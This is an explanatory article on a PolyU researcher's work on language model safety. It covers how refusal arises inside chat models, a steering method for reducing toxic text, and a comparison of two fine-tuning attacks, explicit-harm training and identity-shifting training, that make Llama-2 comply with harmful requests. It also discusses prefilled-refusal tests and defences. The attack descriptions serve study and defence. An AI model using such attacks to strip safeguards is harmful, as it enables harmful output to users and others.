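# Chak Tou Leong's doctoral research at Hong Kong Polytechnic University

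## Education, research group and publications

Chak Tou Leong is a researcher in language model safety and interpretability who began doctoral study in the Department of Computing at Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). Most of Leong's safety work concerns refusal, when a chat model declines a request, often opening with a word such as "Sorry". Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful text, a process called safety alignment. Leong studies where inside the model a refusal comes from, and what has gone wrong there when the model complies with a harmful request instead.

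A few harmful training examples are enough to undo a model's safety alignment, and so is a jailbreak, an input written to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Testing a model's answers can show that its alignment failed, but two models may fail the same test for different reasons, and the repair depends on the reason. This is why Leong is interested in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by how its internal parts work.

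### Education and position

Leong's personal homepage also gives the names Cooper and Zetao Liang (梁泽涛) and lists a 2022 BEng from the School of Computer Science at Wuhan University. Leong then began a doctorate at PolyU under Wenjie (Maggie) Li.

In May 2026 Leong's public self-description was still "third-year PhD student" at PolyU. The year is probably out of date, since Leong was already in the second year around the start of 2024, but the papers are consistent with the affiliation. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) listed PolyU as Leong's institution in October 2025, and Li is the last author of a first-author paper Leong published in July 2026. Whether Leong has since completed the doctorate or moved to a new post is unconfirmed.

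### The papers

Leong is first or joint first author of three papers on safety. The earliest, *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (2023), presents a method that finds an internal direction associated with toxic output and pushes the model the opposite way. Leong and Yi Cheng share first authorship, and the other authors are Jiashuo Wang, Jian Wang and Li. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) compares two fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker trains an aligned model further on a few examples so that it complies with harmful requests. Leong's co-authors on this paper are Cheng, Kaishuai Xu, Jian Wang, Hanlin Wang and Li.

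Chat systems insert fixed tokens, called the template, between the user's instruction and the model's reply. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Qingyu Yin, Jian Wang and Li argued that refusal depends too heavily on the information the model gathers at those tokens. They posted the paper in February 2025, and it appeared that July among the long papers of the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna. A reported oral presentation there is unconfirmed.

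*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* belongs to the same line of work, with Yin as first author and Leong as second. Developers train reasoning models to write out a chain of thought before answering, and the paper is about the sudden loss of refusal at the end of that chain.

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024), a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concerns a different part of alignment, training on human preferences. It starts from a common method called direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the answer people prefer relative to the other. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference to keep the trained model from changing too much. Some variants drop the reference to save memory, but become less stable. Another, TDPO, keeps the model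 closer to the reference by comparing their probabilities for every word in the vocabulary at every token. For a 1,024-token input to Google's Gemma, that means a table of more than 260 million numbers.

Yin and Leong, who contributed equally, replaced that comparison with a much smaller one. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an internal vector as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. For Gemma-2-2B the list has about 16,000 entries, of which fewer than 50 have significant values at a time. The method pools each feature over the tokens of an answer, keeps the largest features from the trained model and from the reference, and penalises the squared difference between the two. Because the reference never changes, its values need computing only once, before training starts. Yin and colleagues reported win rate gains of around five percentage points on two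 benchmarks, which test general answer quality rather than refusal, using 17.6% less computation than TDPO's second version. The sparse autoencoder links the paper to the rest of Leong's work, although researchers mostly use such tools to examine what a model is doing, and this method uses one to train the model.

Leong's other papers are less closely related to safety. Two come from the dialogue research in Li's group. *COOPER* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides a difficult conversational goal among several agents, each handling one aspect. For emotional support, the aspects are exploring the person's problem, comforting them and helping them act. Each agent summarises the state of its aspect and proposes topics for the next turn, and a trained ranker picks among the proposals. The system outperformed the competing methods on both emotional support and persuasion.

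In *Target-oriented Proactive Dialogue Systems with Personalization*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) worked on systems that steer a conversation towards a preset goal while adapting to the user. Each goal pairs a type of dialogue act with a topic. Suitable data did not exist, so they used role-play to generate TopDial, a dataset of about 18,000 conversations.

In the factuality paper, *Expanding before Inferring*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce false statements by adding layers to a trained model without further training. They interpolated between the weights of two neighbouring layers and inserted the resulting layer between them. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the main score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose slightly, from 43.13 to 43.90, while its accuracy on a set of common-sense reasoning questions fell from 72.67 to 72.41. The best results came from adding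 the new layers to a stronger existing method, which raised Mistral-7B-Instruct from 62.62 to 65.56 on the same TruthfulQA measure.

Leong returned to reasoning models in 2026, this time to change how they reason. Their chains of thought are often padded or unfaithful to how the model reaches its answer, and the usual methods for fixing this need reinforcement learning or examples of model reasoning to imitate. In *Finding RELIEF*, Leong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short synthetic questions and answers in which the model affirms that its reasoning has the desired trait. This shifted the models' reasoning towards that trait, and the method matched or beat the alternatives while using fewer training resources. The co-authors were Dingwei Chen, Heming Xia, Yin, Sunbowen Lee, Jian Wang and Li.

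| Venue or date | Paper | Subject | Leong's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2023 | Leong and colleagues | Reducing toxic text | Joint first of 5 |
| EMNLP 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Personalised target-oriented dialogue | Fourth of 5 |
| AAAI 2024 | Cheng and colleagues | Emotional support and persuasion | Fourth of 8 |
| Posted May 2024 | Leong and colleagues | Fine-tuning attacks | First of 6 |
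| ICML 2025 | Yin and colleagues | Preference training | Joint first of 11 |
| ACL 2025 | Leong and colleagues | Refusal and the chat template | First of 4 |
| EMNLP 2025 | Chen and colleagues | Factuality | Fourth of 9 |
| Posted October 2025 | Yin and colleagues | Refusal in reasoning models | Second of 10 |
| Findings of ACL 2026 | Leong and colleagues | Shaping reasoning | First of 7 |

(EMNLP is the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, and AAAI the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.)

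Li is an author of every paper here except the one on factuality, and Jian Wang is an author of six of the nine. Leong's closest collaborator up to May 2024 was Cheng, a fellow member of PolyU's Department of Computing, who worked on all four papers from that period. From November 2024 it was Yin, of Zhejiang University, and the research shifted at the same time from dialogue towards the internals of aligned models and reasoning models. Yin worked on *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* during an internship at the Chinese technology company Xiaohongshu.

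Leong also keeps a public GitHub reading list on language model interpretability. According to SourcePulse's *Awesome-LLM-Interpretability* entry, it contains tutorials, software libraries, surveys, papers and blog posts. Leong's known public views on AI risk are those stated in the papers, and they stay close to the experiments: current safety alignment is fragile, and different attacks call for different defences.

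### One harmful request inside a model

The safety papers share a small set of concepts and techniques, which one example can explain. Suppose a user types "How can I make a bomb," a request Leong and colleagues use in the fine-tuning study, into an aligned chat model.

The chat system first wraps the request in its template. The template region is the set of fixed tokens (words or pieces of words) between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The model then turns every token, including those in the template, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model in the fine-tuning study, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

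This vector is the beginning of the residual stream, the running vector for each token, which every layer of the model reads and adds to. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), and leaving aside some rescaling, its effect is a plain sum:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Layers only add to the stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the contributions of all the parts. Researchers in this area can therefore examine one contribution alone.

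The model predicts the first word of its reply from the stream at the last token of the template, several tokens after the word "bomb". The MLP cannot move information between tokens because it works on one token's vector at a time. Each layer also has many attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores each earlier token for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current stream. For the harmfulness of the request to influence the first word of the reply, some head, or a relay of heads over several layers, has to carry that information forward.

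After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these logits into probabilities. For the bomb request, an aligned model should give "Sorry" a higher logit than "Sure". The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, so the first word strongly influences everything after it.

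If the reply begins with "Sorry", the logit lens can show roughly where in the network that became the likely outcome. It reads an internal vector as scores over the next word by applying the model's final conversion step early, to the stream halfway through the network or to the output of one attention block. If "Sorry" scores low after one layer and high a few layers later, the layers in between are the ones to examine. Readings from early layers may be unreliable, since the model was never trained to make those vectors usable as predictions.

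The logit lens can only express things as words. To look for something more abstract, such as harmfulness, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether they carry some information. Leong and colleagues built theirs from averages. They took the last-token vectors for a set of harmful instructions and for a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, and the further a new vector points along it, the more harmful the probe rates the instruction. Yin and colleagues, in the work on reasoning models, fitted the direction by logistic regression:

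probability of refusal = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the internal vector, w and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They call the output the refusal score. Leong and colleagues trained their probe to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones, whereas Yin and colleagues trained theirs to separate refusals from ordinary answers. A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still comply, so a high score on a harmfulness probe does not guarantee a refusal.

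A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, which might sit in the vector and affect nothing. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by replacing an internal vector from one input with that from another to see how much the output depends on it. This needs a second request that matches the first as closely as possible, such as Leong and colleagues' example, "How can I make a pie." The researcher runs the model on the bomb request and saves the stream at one layer and one token, then runs the pie request, overwrites the stream at the same layer and token with the saved vector, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the model now leans towards "Sorry" in answer to the pie request, the saved vector held something that refusal depends on.

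Leong and colleagues wrote 55 harmful instructions and made a harmless version of each by changing as few words as they could, because a patch carries over every difference between the two requests, including any unrelated to harm. They score each patch by the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure", on a scale from 0 (no refusal restored) to 1 (refusal fully restored). Repeating the patch for every layer and token maps where the relevant information is as it moves through the model.

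Patching copies in a whole vector from another run. Steering is a lighter intervention that adds or subtracts a vector inside the model while it runs, to change its behaviour without retraining. Yin and colleagues draw on a 2024 result by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction often controls refusal. Adding that direction to the stream makes the model more likely to refuse, even when the request is for a pie recipe, while removing it may let the bomb request through. Steering can also change other behaviours if someone can find the right direction, and Leong's first safety paper applied it to toxic text.

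## Reducing toxic text by reversing a direction inside the model

When Leong's first safety paper appeared at EMNLP in December 2023, researchers still used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for much of their work on harmful output. GPT-2 only continues text and has no safety training to make it refuse harmful requests, so researchers gave it the start of a passage and measured how often the continuation was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or insulting. Detoxification meant reducing how often this happened without making the text less fluent.

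The toxicity comes from the training data, which includes racist, sexist and violent web text. Xu, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Leashing the Inner Demons* that language models can amplify this toxicity. They also proposed a way for a model to detoxify itself without a large extra corpus or an outside classifier, and Leong and colleagues had the same aim.

### Earlier methods

The most direct approach is fine-tuning. DAPT, for example, trains the model further on web text with the toxic parts removed. Updating all the weights takes a lot of computation for a large model, and it can make the model worse at other tasks.

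Decoding methods use extra trained models to adjust the probabilities of the next word, without changing the original language model's weights. GeDi uses a second language model to estimate whether each possible next word would make the text toxic. DExperts uses two extra models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, and favours words that are more likely under the non-toxic model than under the toxic one. Changing the probabilities directly can make the text less fluent.

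Self-debiasing, which Timo Schick, Sahana Udupa and Hinrich Schütze introduced in 2021, needs no training and no second model. It puts a sentence such as "The following text is harmful:" in front of the prompt, which makes toxic continuations more likely. It then runs the model again without that sentence and lowers the probability of the words the sentence made more likely.

Leong and colleagues kept the prefix but applied the correction inside the model, so their method is a form of steering. They measure how the prefix changes each attention head's output, a change they call toxification, and shift the output in the opposite direction. Attention heads are a natural place to intervene because the prefix can affect the continuation only through them.

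### The two passes

The method runs the model twice for every new token. In the first pass, the model processes two versions of the prompt. One begins "The following text is abusive, harmful, negative, obscene, racist, rude and toxic", and the other "The following text is kind, polite, positive, respectful and supportive". At the last token, each head has a value vector, the mixture of information it has gathered from the text so far. Subtracting the positive version from the negative one gives that head's toxification direction:

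Δv = v(negative) − v(positive)

The second pass uses the original prompt with no prefix, and changes only the value vector v at the last token, since changing earlier tokens would pull the continuation away from the prompt. Two factors set the size of the correction:

λ_norm = 1 + ‖Δv‖

λ_sim = 1 + max(0, cos(v, p))

Here ‖Δv‖ is the length of the difference vector, and p is the head's value vector at the end of the negative prefix. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The correction is therefore stronger for a head that responds very differently to the two prefixes, or whose current output resembles its output on the negative prefix:

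v_new = v − (λ_norm)^α · (λ_sim)^β · Δv

The exponents α and β control how much each factor counts. Leong and colleagues chose 0.4 and 0.6 after trying a range of values. The last step restores the original length:

v_final = v_new · ‖v‖ / ‖v_new‖

They compute these lengths over all the heads in a layer together, so one head's vector may grow while another's shrinks. This keeps the result close to what the rest of the layer normally receives, and it preserved fluency in their tests.

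For a worked example, take a layer with one head and vectors of two numbers, all invented. If the negative prompt gives (1.2, 1.0) and the positive one (0.7, 1.0), then Δv is (0.5, 0), its length is 0.5, and λ_norm is 1.5. Let the current vector be (1, 1) and the prefix vector (1, 0). The cosine between them is about 0.71, so λ_sim is 1.71. The strength of the correction is 1.5^0.4 × 1.71^0.6, or about 1.62, which gives

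v_new ≈ (1, 1) − 1.62 × (0.5, 0) ≈ (0.19, 1.00)

This vector has length 1.02, while the original had length 1.41. Scaling it back to the original length gives about (0.26, 1.39). The first number, where the two prefixes differed, has fallen by about three quarters. The second has grown by 39%, only because of the rescaling.

### Results on GPT-2 large

Leong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 large with 9,907 prompts (7,785 non-toxic and 2,122 toxic) from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of passages from English web text. The model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and a classifier scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. The toxicity figures below are the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or higher. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency, is lower when a larger model, GPT-2 XL, gives the text a higher probability.

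| Method | Toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 large | 38.2% | 11.29 | 84.2% | 11.85 | 774 |
| DAPT | 18.9% | 19.72 | 57.0% | 22.47 | 774 |
| GeDi | 24.8% | 38.21 | 34.2% | 47.42 | 1,129 |
| DExperts | 10.0% | 12.55 | 42.2% | 13.59 | 2,322 |
| Self-debiasing, strongest setting | 20.3% | 21.09 | 65.5% | 23.32 | 774 |
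| Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 13.14 | 62.5% | 13.77 | 774 |

Toxification reversal more than halved the rate on non-toxic prompts, with a small loss of fluency. The effect was weaker on toxic prompts, most of which still led to at least one toxic continuation. The method beat self-debiasing on every measure. The paper states that the method detoxified better than the fine-tuning methods, but DAPT, one of those methods, had a lower rate on toxic prompts.

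The positive prefix mainly helps fluency. When Leong and colleagues compared the negative prompt with the plain prompt instead, toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell further, to 15.2%, but perplexity rose to 15.76.

DExperts had lower toxicity and perplexity than toxification reversal on both sets of prompts, although it needs three times as many parameters. GeDi had lower toxicity only on toxic prompts, and its text was much less fluent. Leong and colleagues argued that the automatic scores probably overstate the performance of both methods. Their classifier was trained on other RealToxicityPrompts passages, and the extra models in DExperts and GeDi may have learned similar patterns. When the researchers read the output themselves, they found that the classifier more often mistook toxic text from these two methods for non-toxic.

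They also ran a human evaluation, in which three graduate students judged 150 pairs of continuations, 50 each against DAPT, DExperts and self-debiasing. In the comparison with DExperts, the students picked toxification reversal as less toxic more than twice as often as they picked DExperts, and rated the two about equally fluent. This supports the reply only weakly, because agreement between the raters was low, with a kappa of 0.244, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students also compared single continuations, whereas the automatic measure depends on the worst of 25, so DExperts could do worse in the human evaluation and still do better on the automatic measure. The human evaluation did not include GeDi.

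Two later groups reran the method. One of them, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), scored the text with Google's Perspective API in *DESTEIN*. Toxification reversal lowered GPT-2 large's toxicity rate from 56.7% to 23.5%, compared with 31.4% for GeDi and 8.9% for DExperts. These results can't show whether the original scores were inflated, because Leong and colleagues had trained their classifier to imitate the same API.

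*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) also used the API but sampled at a low temperature, where the model nearly always picks its most likely word. On 1,199 especially difficult prompts, with three continuations each, the unmodified model's rate was 63.9%. DExperts reduced it to 56.2%, toxification reversal to 32.1% and GeDi to 25.0%. DExperts may have done badly because a modest change in probabilities rarely displaces a word that is already much more likely than the alternatives, which is the reason Saglam and Kalogerias give for another decoding method's failure. Whether DExperts or toxification reversal does better therefore depends on how the model samples its words, and the evidence that DExperts' original scores were inflated is still mostly those 50 human comparisons.

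### Where the method acts

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from correcting the middle and upper layers. When Leong and colleagues switched off the correction in the bottom 16 layers, the method worked almost as well and took 756 milliseconds per sample instead of 828. Correcting only the lower layers did little to reduce toxicity.

The logit lens showed a similar pattern for one prompt, "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to". Leong and colleagues picked 14 violent or obscene verbs, such as "slap", that had a high probability in the unmodified model, and tracked their combined probability through the network. In the unmodified model, it rose to nearly 100% at layer 24 and was still above 20% at the output. With toxification reversal, it was close to zero from around layer 16, and the continuations included "hug you" and "ask for a raise". They chose the prompt because it led the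 unmodified model to produce toxic text, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

### Limits and access to the weights

The method can remove only the kinds of harmful content that the model associates with words in the prefix, such as "abusive" or "racist". For other kinds, the two prefixes will produce no useful difference to subtract. Leong and colleagues expected this to be a particular problem for small models.

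When Li and colleagues applied the method to a larger model, LLaMA2-7B, the toxicity rate fell from 55.0% to 31.8%, but perplexity rose from 17.7 to 84.0. Perplexity rose about as steeply on two other models of similar size. Li and colleagues were presenting a competing method, and better settings might have reduced the damage, but the method clearly doesn't always preserve fluency as well as it did on GPT-2 large.

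Toxification reversal applies its correction even when the model would not have produced toxic text. Saglam and Kalogerias tested it on BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts, only 1.4% of which led the unmodified GPT-2 large to toxic text. The method lowered this to 0.2% but raised perplexity from 4.80 to 7.62.

Finally, the method has to change vectors while the model runs, so it can't work on a model that is available only through an API. Leong and colleagues therefore advocated for language models to "become increasingly open and transparent". They argued that research like theirs can help make open models safer by explaining how those models work inside. The same access also lets people add a toxic direction instead of subtracting it, or retrain the model to be harmful.

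### Detoxification since 2023

Later research has turned to newer models, which can still produce toxic text despite safety training. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, and 39.5% of its responses were toxic. They had the model find and rewrite its own toxic sentences, then fine-tuned it to prefer the rewritten versions, which lowered the toxic share to 20.0%. This is also self-detoxification, but they do not cite toxification reversal or compare their method with it.

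The closest successor is DeStein, by Li and colleagues. It computes its directions once, in advance, from toxic passages written by GPT-2 and polite rewrites by GPT-4. It applies them most strongly at the heads where a probe best separates toxic from non-toxic text. In their test on GPT-2 large, DeStein had a toxicity rate of 6.1% and added 14% to the running time, compared with 23.5% and 73% for toxification reversal. Its fluency was also slightly better. Recomputing the direction for every token therefore seems unnecessary.

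Other methods are designed to steer more selectively. *CausalDetox* (2026) looks for the heads that cause toxic output and intervenes only on those. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers individual features from a sparse autoencoder. Strong steering with these features made nearly all of GPT-2's text non-fluent, but Gemma's text stayed fluent. *GAPS* (2026) steers only when the text so far is toxic, to reduce side effects on harmless text. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, this preserved much more general knowledge than constant steering at the same level of toxicity, but it made little difference on a small Qwen-3 model.

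Saglam and Kalogerias adjust the vectors that represent the prompt before they enter the first layer. Their method, TIDE, makes small random changes to these vectors, scores the resulting continuations for toxicity, and moves the vectors in the direction that lowers the score. On the difficult prompts, it cut GPT-2 large's toxicity rate to 0.3%, with lower perplexity than toxification reversal. That figure overstates TIDE's performance because the method stops only when the API also used to evaluate it gives a score below 0.5, although TIDE also did well under a separate classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias left toxification reversal out of their tests on newer models because they considered it too closely tied to GPT-2. Li and colleagues had already run it on LLaMA2, so it can be adapted, though doing so may not be worthwhile.

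Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, locate toxicity in a different part of the network, the MLPs. Suppressing the 500 most toxic vectors there barely helped, because combinations of the remaining ones could produce the same content. So they removed a set of toxic directions from the MLP weights in every layer, which lowered Llama 3.1-8B's average toxicity score from 0.427 to 0.245. They and Leong and colleagues could both be right, since Leong and colleagues corrected only attention heads and didn't test what the MLPs contribute. The heads may carry the prefix's influence forward while the MLPs help turn it into toxic words. Duan and colleagues cite the 2023 paper but don't test its method.

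Two papers on training data cite it only for its test procedure of 25 continuations per prompt. In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) generated detoxifying text with GPT-2 and found that fine-tuning larger models on this text also made them less toxic. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans the training data itself, and its baselines include DExperts and UNIDETOX.

The newer work also examines whether detoxification survives an attack. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report that further fine-tuning easily undoes the detoxification achieved by the usual preference training, so they try to erase the toxic representations instead. Leong had already studied fine-tuning attacks in 2024 and warned that an attacked model may also override steering.

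## How two fine-tuning attacks disable refusal

Leong's warning about steering comes from *No Two Devils Alike*, an early study of what a fine-tuning attack changes inside a model, which Leong and colleagues posted as a preprint in May 2024. dblp, a computer science bibliography, still listed it only as a preprint in April 2025, and there is no sign of a later conference or journal version.

The study compares two attacks that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues described in 2023. Explicit-harm training uses harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Identity training uses examples with no harmful content to teach the model that it is a different assistant that always obeys, and to introduce itself that way in its replies. A company that screens customers' training data for harmful content could catch the explicit-harm examples but miss the identity examples.

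Leong and colleagues wanted to know whether the two attacks do the same damage. They ran both on Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-4 rate the answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Each attack raised the average from about 1 to about 4.5, and roughly three quarters of the answers got a 5. The researchers then picked attacked models with closely matched scores, so that any internal difference between them wouldn't just reflect one attack having gone further.

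The researchers divided refusal into three stages. First, the model recognises that a request is harmful and turns this into a signal to refuse. It then begins the refusal, and finally completes it without adding unsafe content, perhaps giving a reason or a suggestion. The researchers made the beginning a separate stage because changing a model's first words is an especially effective jailbreak. They chose this division in advance, so its value depends on whether attacks affect the stages differently.

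### Recognising harm

Activation patching showed that, in the unmodified 32-layer model, the information that a request is harmful reached the start of the template region at around layer 10 and the final tokens at around layer 14. Later layers turned this information into a signal to refuse.

Leong and colleagues then trained a probe for each layer of the unmodified model, using half of a set of 110 harmful and 110 harmless instructions, and applied the same probes to the attacked models. They tested the probes on the other half and on a second set that included 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. From about layer 14, the probes separated harmful from harmless instructions in all three models. After identity training, they worked about as well as in the original model through the final layer, but after explicit-harm training their performance dropped sharply beyond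 layer 19.

Explicit-harm training also shifted the vectors much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while identity training shifted both by about the same amount. The paper concludes that identity training moves the vectors at right angles to the harmfulness direction. The steady probe results are consistent with this conclusion, but the distances don't show which way the vectors moved.

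The drop beyond layer 19 is harder to interpret because a probe fitted to the original model measures harmfulness along one fixed direction. It will fail if the attacked model loses the information or encodes it along a different direction. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* by fitting new probes to each attacked model. After they trained three newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on explicitly harmful examples, the models complied with at least 97% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. In the late layers, the new probes still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time.

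The choice of token to probe also matters. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt cluster by whether the model refuses. Leong and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, so their probes may have picked up refusal as well as harmfulness. That can't fully explain their results, because the identity-trained model also complied and its signal didn't drop. But Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of harm.

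The original refusal directions seem to weaken during explicit-harm training. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a few harmful examples and found that harmful requests activated those directions less and less. The training therefore probably leaves the information in the network but damages the form in which later layers use it. The claim in Leong's paper that the attack disrupts transmission of the signal is better supported than the claim in its abstract that the attack targets recognition.

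### Beginning the refusal

For the second stage, Leong and colleagues compared the logits of likely first words before and after each attack. The averages in the table cover words whose logit changed by more than 1.

| Change in logit | Explicit-harm training | Identity training |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| Average of suppressed words | −7.0 | −3.9 |
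| Average of boosted words | +4.1 | +3.9 |

A drop of 7 logits cuts a word's odds against an unaffected word by a factor of about 1,100 (e^7), and a drop of 3.9 by a factor of about 50. The two averages cover slightly different lists of words, but the gap is just as clear for "Sorry" alone. The boosted words typically open a compliant answer. Explicit-harm training favoured words that start a numbered list, such as "1" and "First", while identity training favoured words such as "Of" and "Here".

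The researchers used the logit lens to see which parts of the network contributed to these changes. In both attacked models, the last layer's MLP contributed most, mainly by promoting compliant words and much less by suppressing refusals. Attention blocks above layer 23 also promoted compliant words. Only explicit-harm training clearly affected the MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23, making them suppress refusal words.

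The probes began to fail in about the same layers, and the paper infers that these MLPs weaken the refusal signal. This is plausible, but the evidence shows only that the two effects occur in the same place. Restoring the original MLP outputs and checking whether refusal came back would have been a stronger test. The paper found that both attacks act mainly on the upper layers, although the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one as damaging shallow layers and the other as damaging deeper ones.

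Other research suggests that the MLPs are involved. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the MLP neurons whose activity changed most with safety alignment. Copying the activity of about 5% of the neurons from the aligned model into the unaligned one, token by token, restored about 90% of the aligned model's safety. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons had no effect. The result held for Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The study appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. It covers how alignment makes a model safer, but an attack might work through other neurons. The study also doesn't explain how the safety neurons produce their effect.

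### Completing the refusal

An attacked model might still behave safely if its reply started with a refusal. To test this, Leong and colleagues took refusals written by the original model, cut them off at various lengths and made the attacked models continue from there. A safety classifier checked the results. Even with 50 tokens of refusal already written, the attacked models still gave unsafe replies about half as often as they did without a prefix.

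Identity training did more damage at this stage than explicit-harm training, although it had left the harm signal intact and suppressed refusal words less. Adding Llama-2's default safety instructions to the prompt helped only a little against either attack.

The same failure occurs when the model chooses its own opening. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful cybersecurity examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. In 22 of those 32 cases, it began by refusing but then produced harmful content.

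### Do different attacks need different defences?

Leong and colleagues concluded that the two attacks need different defences. They inferred this from how the attacks differ inside the model and didn't test any defences. A defence that protects the harm signal in the upper layers should help against explicit-harm training but do little against identity training, which doesn't disrupt that signal.

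The evidence for this is narrow: one model with 7 billion parameters, two attacks and a few hundred instructions. The researchers acknowledge that using one model limits how far the results generalise. They argue that the two attacks cover the most common scenarios, that a model with extensive safety training is a credible place to study how safeguards fail, and that others can apply the same methods elsewhere. These are good reasons to choose Llama-2-7B-Chat for a case study, but other models may respond differently. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), identity-shifting examples barely changed the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

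The argument about identity training also has a gap. The probes show that the harm signal is still readable, but nobody patched the attacked model to check whether the signal still affects its output. If it doesn't, identity training has damaged the link between recognition and refusal too, and the two attacks are more alike than the probe results suggest.

Both attacks promote compliant words in the last layers and damage completion, so a defence aimed at those effects might work against either. If the harm signal also survives explicit-harm training, as the newer studies suggest, the clearest difference between the attacks shrinks. Even harmless training data can have a similar effect. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews evidence that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens safety, and does so quickly. *DataShield* (2026) found that models still separated harmful from harmless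 prompts after such training but had become more likely to comply.

*Representation Noising* (2024) tested a defence directly against identity training. The defence makes a model's internal representations of harmful text less useful to an attacker. Identity training raised the harmfulness score of an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.02 to 4.2 out of 5, and that of a protected one from 1.03 to 3.4. The paper counts this as a successful defence, but a model that scores 3.4 is still badly compromised. The result fits the view that protection against harmful examples carries over only partly to identity training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also calls for customised safety strategies.

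Several newer defences protect particular parts of the refusal process. *HARC* (2026) ties together a model's internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, which should make it harder for the model to recognise harm and comply anyway. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related tokens close to its original level.

Tian and colleagues protect both the beginning and the completion of a refusal. Their method, SafeHold, is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model. It adds two terms to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

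total loss = customer's loss + 0.6 × first-word loss + 1.0 × full-refusal loss

Both new terms use eight harmful requests that the company chooses in advance. The first-word loss measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply have moved from the original model's. The full-refusal loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each token of a complete refusal.

After explicit-harm training without a defence, the five models in the study complied with an average of 95.1% of harmful coding requests. The first-word loss alone reduced this to 71.9%, the full-refusal loss alone to 43.3%, and the two together to 23.1%, below the models' 52.0% before the attack. This is good evidence that a defence has to cover the whole refusal. But Tian and colleagues trained only on explicitly harmful data, so SafeHold may not stop identity training. It also can't protect a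 model whose weights are public, because an attacker can train without it.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) takes another approach, which doesn't depend on refusal, by removing weights involved in producing harmful content. After fine-tuning on a harmless dataset, the three pruned models had harmfulness scores 32% to 88% lower than the unpruned ones. If pruning also works against deliberate attacks, it will matter less which stage of refusal an attack damages.

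### Detecting harm in an attacked model

The probes at layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate after both attacks. Leong and colleagues therefore suggested that such probes could flag harmful requests to fine-tuned or attacked versions of a model, without a separate classifier such as Llama Guard.

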